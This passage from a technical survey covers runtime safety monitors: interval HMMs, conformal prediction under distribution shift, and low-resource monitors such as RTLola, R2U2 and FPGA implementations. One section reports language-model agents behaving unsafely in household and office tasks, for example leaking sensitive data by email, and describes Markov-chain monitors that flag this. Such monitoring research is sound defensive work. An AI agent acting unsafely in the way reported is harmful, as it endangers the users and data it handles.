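A simpler alternative is to learn an ordinary HMM, with a single value for each probability, from the observed frequencies. On evadeV-5-3, this model's areas were 0.761 and 0.171, almost identical to the ideal monitor's 0.761 and 0.170. The interval model's were 0.706 and 0.214. Its average estimate on safe runs was about a quarter higher than the ideal monitor's, so the ordinary HMM was clearly more accurate by this measure.

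The averages don't show how often each model understated the risk, though, and that is the error that matters for caution. The plain HMM understated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost always overstated it. Most of the understatements were marginal, and an engineer might reasonably accept them on a model like this in return for fewer needless alarms.

Rare events are the stronger reason to use intervals. Skurka and colleagues built a model called unlikely-15, with 15 sections that are increasingly hard to reach. A different trace leads into each section, and the learner needs several visits to a section to estimate its risk. They searched for 100 traces with a positive risk. The plain HMM rated some high-risk traces as low-risk because it had based its probabilities on very few visits to some sections. The interval model still had wide intervals in those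 sections and overstated the risk.

In an example with invented numbers, 60% of runs through a section end badly, but only one of the four runs in the data did. Four runs would include at most one bad run 18% of the time. The plain HMM would estimate the danger at 25%. With a strength of 10, the interval would run from 7% to 79%, and the monitor would use the upper end. With an alarm threshold of 50%, only the interval monitor would raise an alarm.

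Directed sampling also helped, more on some models than others. On coarse evadeV-6-3, it reduced the average distance from the ideal monitor's estimates from 0.075 to 0.047, and it matched the final result of undirected learning after exploring about two thirds as many states. On airport-A-7-10-10, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012, probably because ordinary runs covered the important situations well enough.

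### Where learning failed

On coarse snakes and ladders, the interval monitor understated the risk for a noticeable number of traces, and the plain HMM did so for even more. At some thresholds the interval monitor missed more dangerous runs than the ideal monitor, even though its false-negative area was smaller overall. The likely cause is the missing variables. When the learner merges states that behave differently, the next step depends on more than the merged state. No choice of probabilities within the intervals then reproduces the true system, so taking the maximum over those choices gives no protection. The other coarse models showed no significant problem of this kind.

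Model size was a greater obstacle. Skurka and colleagues report that no method, with or without a system model, learned a reasonable monitor for airport-A-7-40-20 or the coarse version of airport-B-7-40-20, and that all the estimates were far from the ideal ones. They suspect that the stopping threshold was too high and that violations were too rare in these models. The experiment on the full version of airport-B-7-40-20 did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

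Junges and colleagues successfully monitored some models at least as large as these when the probabilities were given. Their Airport-A model had 20,910 states, and every test run met the time limit. Learning the probabilities is therefore harder at this scale than using them, at least with the present prototype. An engineer who needs a large model would have to supply more of the probabilities from other knowledge or find a smaller set of states that still determines the danger.

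### Markov models of language-model agents

Some researchers learn Markov chains from the runs of language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model choose actions such as opening files or operating appliances. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) describe each situation by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They count the transitions between situations and use the counts to calculate the probability of staying safe. In simulated household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases without a monitor. Prompting it to reconsider whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% of cases, but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%.

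Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 runs, although by their own analysis even the weaker of two statistical guarantees would require 185 to 1,016 runs. They also tested the method on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor's false-alarm rate on safe runs was 0% when it required a 30% probability of staying safe, 75% when it required 50%, and 100% when it required 70%. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error.

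In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 office and programming tasks and learned a separate Markov chain for each of four task categories. The chains have five risk levels, from safe to violated. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. But the task category alone predicts violations almost as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 97% of the violations in the full data set and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the chains learned anything about how a run develops.

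The agents' behaviour also depends on more than the current risk level. Dhodapkar and Pishori's statistical test rejected the Markov property, and including the two preceding levels raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. But having the monitor remember one preceding level did not change its detection or false-alarm rate. The models in *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) predict failed tasks instead of safety violations. In three data sets, an agent's last action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about its next one, and earlier actions added much less information.

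Both safety monitors use a single estimate for each probability and treat the state as visible. SafetyDrift's program for assigning risk levels can detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of it. An HMM could represent the content as a hidden state. Dhodapkar and Pishori calculated a 95% confidence interval for each transition probability in their combined model, such as 0.11 to 0.16 for a direct step from mild risk to a violation. Their monitor does not use confidence intervals, although the chains for single categories are estimated from fewer runs and are less certain.

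## Monitoring with a trained predictor instead of a system model

Most of the monitors described so far need a model of the system, and even the interval HMMs of Skurka and colleagues need a list of its states and the possible moves between them. Such a list may be impossible to write for a car that a neural network steers through traffic. Engineers can instead record many runs, train a program to predict what happens next, and measure how wrong its predictions are. They do not need to understand how the predictor works, because the statistical bound depends only on its errors.

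### Robustness as a margin

The monitor must convert the predictor's output into a number that shows how close the system is to danger. Researchers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that vary over time. A run's robustness is the margin by which it meets the requirement, and is negative if the run breaks it.

For the condition "at least 0.3 metres from the wall", the robustness is the distance minus 0.3. For "A and B" it is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger. For "always" it is the smallest value over the period, and for "at some point" the largest. Suppose a car must always stay at least 0.3 metres from the wall, and the predicted distances for the next five steps are 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 metres. The predicted robustness is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 metres. The monitor also needs an estimate of how much lower the true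 value could be.

### A bound from past errors

Split conformal prediction takes this bound from calibration runs, which engineers keep apart from the training data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the procedure. For each of K calibration runs, the engineers subtract the true robustness from the predicted one, so a large positive error means that the predictor was too optimistic. They sort the errors and choose the p-th smallest as the bound C, where δ is the error rate they accept and

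p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

During operation, the monitor subtracts C from every predicted robustness and raises an alarm if the result is not positive.

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 10%, p is 100 · 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 2.5 metres. If the predictor predicts a margin of 4 metres, the guaranteed margin is 1.5 metres and the monitor raises no alarm. If it predicts 2 metres, the monitor raises an alarm, although the prediction contains no violation.

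The proof assumes only that the new run comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs and that the order of the runs carries no information, a property called exchangeability. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted. With a probability of 90% it is among the 90 smallest, and then it cannot exceed C. The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but C is then large and the monitor raises many needless alarms. When Zhao and colleagues compared three neural networks on simulated drones, the least accurate one gave the most conservative bounds.

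Like testing, conformal prediction needs a great deal of data to certify very low error rates. The p-th smallest error exists only if K is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 9 runs for an error rate of 10%, 999 runs for 0.1%, and almost a billion runs for one in a billion.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over runs like the calibration runs and does not apply to the run in progress. If one run in ten is foggy and the predictor is far too optimistic in fog, the bound may fail in every foggy run while the guarantee still holds.

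The guarantee is also weak when violations are rare. The monitor can miss a violation only when the error exceeds C, which happens in at most 10% of runs. But if only 5% of runs contain a violation, the monitor could miss all of them without breaking the guarantee. To guarantee detection of nine in ten violations at this frequency, a designer would need to lower the 10% limit to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration runs.

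Engineers can also calibrate a monitor on one kind of run to get a guarantee for that kind. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a failure detector for a two-armed robot. The detector's threshold is calibrated only on normal runs, which limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures.

### When conditions change

The proof does not apply if the new run comes from a different source than the calibration runs, for example because the calibration runs came from a simulator or a sensor has since worn out. Researchers call this distribution shift.

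Robust conformal prediction assumes that the shift has a known limit ε. One measure of shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most 5%, an error that exceeds C in 5% of calibration runs exceeds it in at most 10% of new runs. In the example with 99 runs, the engineers would therefore use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If ε is as large as the accepted error rate, no finite bound exists and the monitor must always raise an alarm.

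Small changes can use up most of this allowance. Zhao and colleagues simulated a swarm of five drones flying past obstacles, with a reference speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. They accepted an error rate of 20%, and estimated a shift of 0.14 for a requirement on the swarm and 0.172 for a requirement on a single drone. For the swarm, this shift moves the bound from the 401st smallest of 500 errors to the 471st. The ordinary bound held less often than the required 80%, while the robust bound held at least that often. But they estimated the shift partly from the test runs, which engineers do not have before deployment, and they acknowledge that ε is often unknown in practice.

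Their work also extends prediction to requirements on communication between drones, and offers two variants that bound each condition separately, so an operator can see which part of a requirement is at risk. The direct method took 0.05 seconds per check for five drones and 0.09 seconds for ten, not counting the prediction itself. One variant took 3.1 seconds for five drones and 7.8 for ten, and the other took 0.09 and 0.19.

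Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, assumes no limit on the shift. It corrects its working error rate δₜ as the true outcomes arrive:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. An error above the bound lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious. An error within the bound raises δₜ by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one error in ten exceeds the bound.

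The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over time. With these settings, the share of errors above the bound is at most 10% plus 21/T after T steps. This limit is 20.5% after 200 steps and 11% after 2,100 steps, which take three and a half minutes at ten decisions a second. The errors above the bound may also cluster where the system is in most danger, and if one leads to a collision, later corrections cannot undo it.

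The corrections also arrive late, because the true robustness over the next five steps is known only five steps later. Lin and colleagues' algorithm then compares the old prediction's error with the current bound, not the bound in force when the monitor made that prediction. Strictly, the long-run average therefore describes this delayed comparison, not the alarm decisions. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation with Multi-Step Coverage* (2026) addresses the problem of late corrections.

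Two other approaches try to keep the calibration data useful. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions, which requires some data from them. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether exchangeability still holds and switches to the adaptive method if it does not.

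### Two simulated cars in unfamiliar conditions

Lin and colleagues use a monitor that predicts violations directly. They argue against a simpler response to distribution shift, raising an alarm whenever the inputs look unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. When they changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the controller often kept the pole upright in situations very unlike its training.

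It uses the last five states to predict the next five, and adds retraining to adaptive conformal prediction. When a prediction is badly wrong, the monitor saves the data. Engineers later group the saved data and train an extra predictor for each group. During operation, the monitor chooses the predictor whose group best fits the current situation.

In the first case study, a simulated F1Tenth car drives through a hallway 1.5 metres wide with four right-angled turns. A neural network steers it using 21 laser distance readings, and the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. To create unfamiliar conditions, Lin and colleagues removed three or five of the readings or added noise to all of them. They collected 407 normal runs and 200 for each fault. In the second case study, a race car must stay at least 5.4 metres from every other vehicle. Its controller was trained with one other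 vehicle, but the car meets up to five. Lin and colleagues used 67 normal runs and 85 to 99 for each larger number of vehicles.

The table gives recall (the share of violations the monitor predicted) followed by precision (the share of alarms that were correct). All values are averages over ten trials in the most severe conditions.

| Method | Five readings missing | Strongest noise | Five other vehicles |
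|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a bound | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Split conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

With five readings missing, adaptive calibration detected no more violations than split conformal prediction, and nearly all the improvement came from retraining. In the other two conditions, adaptive calibration raised recall but lowered precision considerably, and retraining restored part of the lost precision. With five other vehicles on the track, about four in ten alarms were still false. The full method warned of violations an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a possible five.

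The robust method's low recall is odd, because its bound cannot be smaller than the ordinary method's when both use the same calibration runs. The robust method also had no valid guarantee here, since by Lin and colleagues' estimate the shift exceeded their accepted error rate of 10% in every condition.

The last row shows the monitor's performance after it has gathered data on a fault, not when the fault first occurs. Lin and colleagues fitted the extra predictors to each condition, with up to 4,000 passes through the data in the hallway study. They also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's state and all obstacles. The missing laser readings affected only the controller, so the experiments do not test how well the method handles hidden states.

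### Separate bounds for different manoeuvres

At a junction, a car may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and only some of these may be safe. A single interval for the robustness must then cover everything from a clear violation to a comfortable margin, so it is little help to a controller. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate interval for each manoeuvre. A generative model produces many possible futures from the present state, and a classifier sorts them by manoeuvre. The method then calibrates each interval using only runs with that manoeuvre. Each interval has its own 90% guarantee, so accurate predictions for common manoeuvres cannot offset bad predictions for rare ones.

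This reduced the total width of the intervals from 15.4 to 7.4 at a simulated junction where turning right was forbidden, and the monitor always identified the right turn as unsafe. When the requirement also covered another car and a pedestrian whom a tree could hide, the total width fell from 15.0 to 8.5. But the intervals became 18% wider for a requirement that every manoeuvre met, which was to keep away from the other car.

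Rare manoeuvres remain difficult because they supply little calibration data. In a room with four possible routes, two of them rare, some intervals were infinitely wide. A monitor with such an interval has to treat the route as unsafe, but the infinite width does show that data is lacking. Measured coverage for one rare route was 86.2%, somewhat below the target.

Separate intervals are most useful when the monitored car can choose its own manoeuvre. If another driver makes the choice, the monitor still has to allow for the most dangerous one, much as it does with an MDP.

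### Images and changing requirements

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) does address hidden states. The monitor receives only images during operation, and engineers need the true states only for training and calibration. The requirements concern the present and the recent past, so the monitor detects danger but does not predict it.

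Operators may also change the requirements between missions, and a bound calibrated for one requirement is not valid for another. Hoxha and colleagues solve this by calibrating a fixed list of building blocks, such as "there was enough clearance throughout the last four steps". If the guaranteed margin is 0.5 for clearance and 0.2 for speed, a requirement for both has a margin of at least 0.2, and a requirement for either has a margin of at least 0.5. Taking the smaller or larger value never raises the error above the largest error among the blocks, so a single bound on that largest error covers every requirement operators can build from the blocks with "and" and "or".

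The researchers compared two designs. The rolling monitor estimates seven current quantities, such as clearance and speed margin, and combines its stored estimates over time. It is easier to train, but its bound must cover the worst error among all the stored steps. The direct monitor estimates the margins of 70 building blocks, each of which already covers a period of time.

They tested both monitors on a simulated robot crossing a path used by pedestrians, with 1,000 calibration runs and an error rate of 10%. The robot always kept enough space in front of it, and the table shows how often each monitor could certify this. One guarantee covers a single randomly chosen moment in a run, and the other covers all moments in the run together.

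| Steps looked back | Rolling, one moment | Direct, one moment | Rolling, whole run | Direct, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 96.7% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 87.4% | 36.2% | 36.5% |

The direct monitor's advantage grows with the period, but the choice of guarantee matters more. A monitor that runs continuously needs a guarantee that covers the whole run, because a single missed danger can cause an accident. With that guarantee, both monitors would often fail to certify a safe robot.

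These figures use a bound calculated for a single requirement. If the requirement changes, the monitor can recalculate the bound from the stored calibration errors without new data, but the guarantee covers only one requirement at a time. A bound that covers the whole family of requirements is at least as large as the bound for any one of them.

Hoxha and colleagues also used recorded traffic from Waymo, a company that operates driverless taxis. One of the harder requirements held 62% of the time. The direct monitor certified it 32.6% of the time when the guarantee covered a single moment, and 4.3% of the time when it covered the whole run. The researchers generated the images from the recordings as small overhead views, so the test does not show how the monitor would perform with a car's own cameras.

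### Verdicts on requirements that never settle

All these methods need requirements that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, which excludes the earlier example of a car that must keep returning to its depot. An ordinary monitor for temporal logic gives a verdict only when every possible continuation leads to the same result. Fischer (2025) reports in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that such monitors never reach a verdict on 43 of the 97 requirements in one collection.

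Fischer's monitor also gives a verdict on these, without a trained predictor. It assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, and it uses only a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible move, not the number of states.

Suppose the car has been driving round a loop of four places, one of them the depot. The monitor builds the Markov chain that makes the observed trace most likely, which contains only the states and moves in that trace. In this chain the car stays in the loop forever and keeps returning to the depot, so the verdict is "true". Fischer proves that the probability of meeting the requirement in such a chain is always 0 or 1, so the verdict is definite. If the latest state is new, the monitor usually has to wait until a state recurs.

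The verdict could be wrong if the loop has an exit that the car has not yet taken. Such an exit would have a probability of at least p_min, and the car would have passed it by every time it left that place. If the car has left every place in the loop at least m times, the confidence score is

(1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ

A score of 100 means the observed trace is at least 100 times as likely under the monitor's chain as under any chain in which the verdict might be wrong. It does not mean the verdict has a 99% chance of being right, because calculating that chance would require a probability for every system the car might be.

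To reach a score of 100, the car must leave each place 44 times if p_min = 0.1 and 46,050 times if p_min = 0.0001. If the true minimum is lower than the engineers assumed, the score is too high. With probability 1, the verdict becomes correct in the long run and the score grows without limit.

Fischer tried the method on a small family of Markov chains in which about 58% of runs meet the requirement. Stopping each run at a score of 100 gave a good estimate of this percentage sooner than giving all runs the same length, but only when the loops were small. In large loops, the monitor had to wait too many steps for every state to recur.

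The monitor must also observe the state itself at every step, and Fischer leaves partial information to future work. On the icy road, the monitor could not determine which states the car had visited from the "icy" readings.

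## Fitting the monitor into limited time, memory and power

Fischer's monitor stores every state and move it has observed, so its memory use grows as new ones appear. Many onboard vehicle computers don't have enough memory for this, although a desktop computer has plenty.

### What is scarce on board

On-board monitors are limited by space, timing, power, weight, cost and access to the system's data, according to the programme of ISSTA/ECOOP (2024), a joint software conference. These limits are extreme on small satellites, where the monitor in *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) has to finish each check within a few milliseconds on processors that use less than one watt.

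A monitor can also endanger a machine by disturbing its timing. Suppose a controller needs 95 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle. If a monitor on the same processor takes 8 milliseconds, the controller's commands arrive late, although neither program contains an error. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that a monitor on a separate processor can cause the same problem if a busy controller has to send it messages. Adding a monitor to a finished machine also changes the machine's weight and power use, which can invalidate earlier tests.

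Engineers can avoid the extra messages by letting the monitor read data that already passes between other components. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) connected the monitor to the flight data logger of superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. The logger already received data from all position sensors and had capacity to spare. They also required the monitor's peak use of time, memory and energy to be known before the flight, so that it could not run out of memory or cause a sudden drop in voltage.

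### What each design costs

The main designs differ in how much they compute when a reading arrives and in how much data they store. The table lists the times Skurka and colleagues measured for one risk estimate on evadeV-6-3, their model with 2,161 states.

| Monitor | Work for each new reading | Working memory | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set estimate | One pass over the transitions | One bit per state | Not measured |
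| Belief from an HMM | One pass, with multiplications | One number per state | 1.8 ms |
| Model check of an interval HMM | A new calculation over the whole trace | Grows with the trace | 20 ms |
| Trained predictor, regression | A fixed, short calculation | Fixed | 0.003 ms |
| Trained predictor, neural network with conformal prediction | A fixed, longer calculation | Fixed | 1.6 ms |
| Finite automaton | One table look-up | The number of the current state | Not measured |

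Regression was 600 times as fast as the HMM, but its risk estimates were less accurate. The interval HMM took 11 times as long as the plain HMM, and the gap should widen on longer traces because the plain HMM needs only the latest reading to update its belief.

Skurka and colleagues say that speed was not the focus of their work, and the times are a poor guide to performance on a vehicle. The conformal monitor ran on a data-centre graphics processor and the others on a server processor. Training took from 9 seconds for the HMM to 345 seconds for the conformal monitor, but it happens only at the design stage.

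By a rough calculation, the beliefs and transitions for evadeV-6-3 would fit on a small computer, such as a microcontroller with a 48 MHz clock, 48 KB of working memory and 256 KB of permanent storage. With four bytes for each probability and two for the number identifying each next state, the old and new beliefs together would take 17 KB of working memory, and the 8,667 transitions would take 52 KB of permanent storage. The calculation leaves out the sensor's probabilities. At ten clock cycles per transition, an update would take about 2 milliseconds.

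The larger model airport-A-7-40-20 has 10,760 states and 56,577 transitions. Its two beliefs would need 86 KB and its transitions 339 KB, so neither would fit. A set estimate for the same model would fit easily because it needs one bit per state and no probabilities. The old and new sets would need less than 3 KB in total, and the transitions 113 KB.

A finite automaton needs the least computation during operation. With 1,000 states and 50 possible readings, its table has 50,000 entries and takes up 100 KB of permanent storage at two bytes per entry. Each look-up takes at most a few dozen clock cycles, or less than a microsecond, however long the trace becomes.

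The difficulty is keeping the number of automaton states small. An automaton built from an HMM has to use one state for many different beliefs, which is safe only if those beliefs require the same verdicts from then on. For logical requirements, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) note in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that the standard construction can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. As an example of such growth, 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. They add that this is less of a problem in practice because requirements are usually short.

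### Bounding memory before deployment

Many on-board checks do not involve a risk estimate. For example, a monitor may check whether a sensor still delivers data, whether two sensors agree or whether an aircraft has left its permitted area. RTLola is a language for specifying such checks. A specification defines input streams, such as altimeter readings, and output streams, which the monitor calculates from them. It also defines triggers, which are conditions that raise an alarm.

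For example, one specification for superARTIS takes the height as an input stream. Once per second, an output stream calculates the average height over the last two minutes. Another calculates the difference between this average and the current height, and a trigger issues a warning when the difference exceeds 50. A difference this large may mean that the altimeter is faulty or that the aircraft has unexpectedly gained or lost height.

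Before deployment, a program analyses which streams use which earlier values. If no calculation uses a value more than three places back in a stream, the monitor never needs to store more than a few of that stream's values. Time windows are harder because the number of readings in a window may have no limit. Schwenger gives the example of a requirement that every request be granted within one second. The monitor has to store the arrival time of each open request, so if a thousand requests arrive within a second, it has to store a thousand arrival times, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every possible request rate.

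A sliding average has the same problem if the monitor must be able to calculate it at any moment, because each reading leaves the window at a different time. RTLola therefore calculates windows only at fixed intervals. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) describes how this limits the memory needed. The monitor divides the window into equal periods, called buckets, and stores a summary of each instead of the separate readings.

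Suppose the monitor calculates the average speed over the last three seconds, once per second. It receives 10.0 at 0.5 seconds, 10.1 at 0.6 seconds and 9.9 at 2.2 seconds. Each bucket stores only a sum and a count:

| Bucket | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 second | 20.1 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 seconds | 9.9 | 1 |

At 3 seconds, the monitor adds up the sums and counts and gets an average of 30.0/3 = 10.0. It then discards the first bucket and starts a new one. If no further readings arrive, the average at 4 seconds is 9.9. These averages are exact because all the readings in a bucket leave the window together. The method also works for counts, sums, minima, maxima and integrals, but not for an exact median, because the medians of the buckets do not determine the median of all the readings.

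The number of buckets is the length of the window multiplied by the number of calculations per second. The two-minute average height, calculated once per second, therefore needs 120 buckets. If each has a 32-bit sum and a 32-bit count, the window takes up 960 bytes, whether the altimeter sends one reading per second or a thousand.

However, the monitor then checks only some of the possible windows. Suppose a barometer should deliver between 9 and 11 readings in any second, and it delivers 3, 7, 7 and 3 in four successive half-seconds. A monitor that counts once per second gets 10 both times and raises no alarm, although the two middle half-seconds together contained 14 readings. Counting the previous second's readings every half-second would reveal this violation, but it would double the number of buckets and calculations and could still miss shorter irregularities. RTLola therefore rejects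 the exact requirement and accepts only versions that need a fixed amount of memory.

### Moving the monitor onto its own chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. It contains many small look-up tables, which perform logical operations, and flip-flops, which store one bit each. RTLola's compiler translates a specification into a hardware description, which design software then fits onto the chip. A monitor running on an FPGA doesn't share processor time or memory with the controller, and it can perform independent calculations in parallel.

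In 2019, Baumeister and colleagues measured the benefit of parallel calculation with a specification of 512 independent checks. When the chip ran the checks one after another, it took 43.83 microseconds for each set of readings. When it ran them in parallel, it took at most 3.77 microseconds, the shortest time their test equipment could measure. Peak power was about 1.58 watts in both cases.

An FPGA may not always be faster than software, and its stronger advantages seem to be low power use and separation from the controller. A more realistic drone specification took 4.28 microseconds per event on the chip, while Schwenger gives 1.5 microseconds per event for RTLola's software interpreter, though the two figures do not come from a direct comparison. Fitting a specification onto the chip usually takes more than 30 minutes, so engineers first test it in the interpreter on recorded data.

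The aircraft study of 2020 produced three monitors for superARTIS. The first checked whether the helicopter crossed any of the 12 sides of its permitted area, the second whether individual sensor readings were plausible, and the third whether the satellite navigation agreed with the motion sensors. The design software reported the following requirements:

| Monitor | Memory | Look-up tables | Idle power | Peak power |
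|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | 2,853 bits | 26,181 | 0.149 W | 1.871 W |
| Sensor plausibility | 4,792 bits | 34,630 | 0.156 W | 2.085 W |
| Sensor agreement | 3,441 bits | 23,261 | 0.150 W | 1.911 W |

No monitor needed more than 600 bytes. Baumeister and colleagues compare the FPGA with a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer that draws 1.1 to 2.7 watts when idle and 2.1 to 6.4 watts at its peak. The FPGA saves the most power when idle, and at its peak it needs about as much as the lowest-power Raspberry Pi. This is little power for a helicopter with a payload of 85 kilograms but too much for a satellite computer limited to one watt.

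Engineers cannot simply extrapolate these requirements to a larger specification. The monitor for a four-sided area needed fewer look-up tables than the one for a three-sided area, because the design software happened to find a better layout. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever the specification changes.

The researchers tested the monitors by replaying recorded flights at their original speed, and had scheduled a flight test. The monitor detected all 12 crossings of the boundary in one recording. Another recording was made while people pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected satellite signals caused large errors. On this recording, the monitor raised 113 alarms about satellite navigation and 36 about disagreement between sensors. Many of the 113 had the same cause, such as too few satellites in range, so a backup controller would need a rule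 for grouping them.

The replays did not test an intervention, because the monitor could not influence the recorded flight. The monitor also had to wait for new data before it could report the result of a timed check, such as whether enough satellite readings had arrived in the last three seconds. This delay is short when sensors deliver up to 100 readings per second, but if the whole data link failed, the alarm about missing data would not reach the controller.

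### RTLola, R2U2 and Copilot in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 a software compiler existed only for Lola, which is simpler than RTLola and has no real-time windows. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) presents a compiler that translates RTLola into Rust and into Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. This compiler and a new interpreter were both faster than the old interpreter, even before further optimisations. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses RTLola to specify a drone monitor that watches for other flying objects in the drone's path. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) adds access to outside data and lists applications in aviation, cars, computer networks and algorithmic fairness.

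R2U2, developed at Iowa State University, checks logical requirements with time limits, such as "the valve closes within five steps". Engineers can load new requirements without recompiling the monitor. Its memory is fixed in advance, as in RTLola, but in R2U2 this is because the time limits in a requirement determine the size of every queue. For example, to check "A holds now, and B holds for the next five steps", the monitor can evaluate A immediately but may have to wait five steps for B, so it needs a queue of up to six entries for A.

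Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, rewrote R2U2 in a form of Rust that runs without an operating system. They also simplified its instructions, so "A or B" now needs one instruction instead of four. The earlier version had to express it using "not" and "and". Across four sets of requirements, the response time fell by a factor of 1.5 to 10.5 and queue memory by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The new version can also settle some requirements earlier, which gives a backup controller more time.

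Aurandt and colleagues then ran it on a microcontroller with the limits assumed in the calculation above.

| Requirements | Number | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Braking control of a sounding rocket | 16 | 2.5 ms |
| Power system of a small satellite | 22 | 5.4 ms |
| Test set about the future | 35 | 5.6 ms |
| Test set about the past | 35 | 8.0 ms |

These times would suit a system that makes ten decisions a second, but they are averages, and a designer has to allow for the slowest step. In *R2U2 Playground*, Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) report that engineers have used R2U2 on aircraft, spacecraft and robots, but warn that its usefulness depends heavily on correct configuration.

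Copilot is a monitoring language used at NASA. According to its documentation, the C programs it generates use constant memory and time. NASA's 2024 slides say that Copilot samples a system's data instead of adding many reporting instructions to its code. This disturbs the system less, but a monitor that samples ten times a second can miss a fault that lasts 50 milliseconds. According to the May 2025 announcement of Copilot 4.4, NASA uses the language in drone test flights, and a companion tool can now use it to build whole flight and robotics applications as well as monitors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) addresses whether the generated programs match their specifications.

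None of these three tools avoids the computation needed to estimate a hidden state. They are fast partly because the requirements they check refer to values that the monitor receives or can calculate directly. An engineer could program a small belief update as a set of output streams, but a model with thousands of states would still require storing thousands of numbers.

### What a cheaper monitor gives up

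Engineers can reduce the time, memory or power a monitor needs by checking less often, checking fewer requirements or using a coarser estimate. The barometer example shows what is lost by checking less often. Replacing a belief with a set estimate may cause many needless alarms. A monitor can also stop checking a requirement during operation.

Ferrando and Cardoso propose a partial monitor for requirements that may become impossible to settle. An ordinary monitor for such requirements gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or undecided. The partial monitor adds a fourth, "give up", meaning that no future observation could lead to a definite verdict. The system can then use the monitor's memory and computing time for something else.

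Their example is a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material. While radiation is low, the monitor waits. If radiation becomes high, the rover must eventually go to a decontamination zone, and the monitor can report success once the rover receives the command to go there. If radiation becomes medium, the rover must keep returning to inspect the tanks forever. The monitor can then never report anything, just as no monitor could determine whether a car will keep returning to its depot. The partial monitor therefore gives up as soon as it observes medium radiation.

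The change requires no extra calculation during operation. At the design stage, a program checks, for each undecided state of the automaton, whether any path leads to "satisfied" or "violated". If none does, the program relabels the state "give up". This takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton, but the automaton may be very large.

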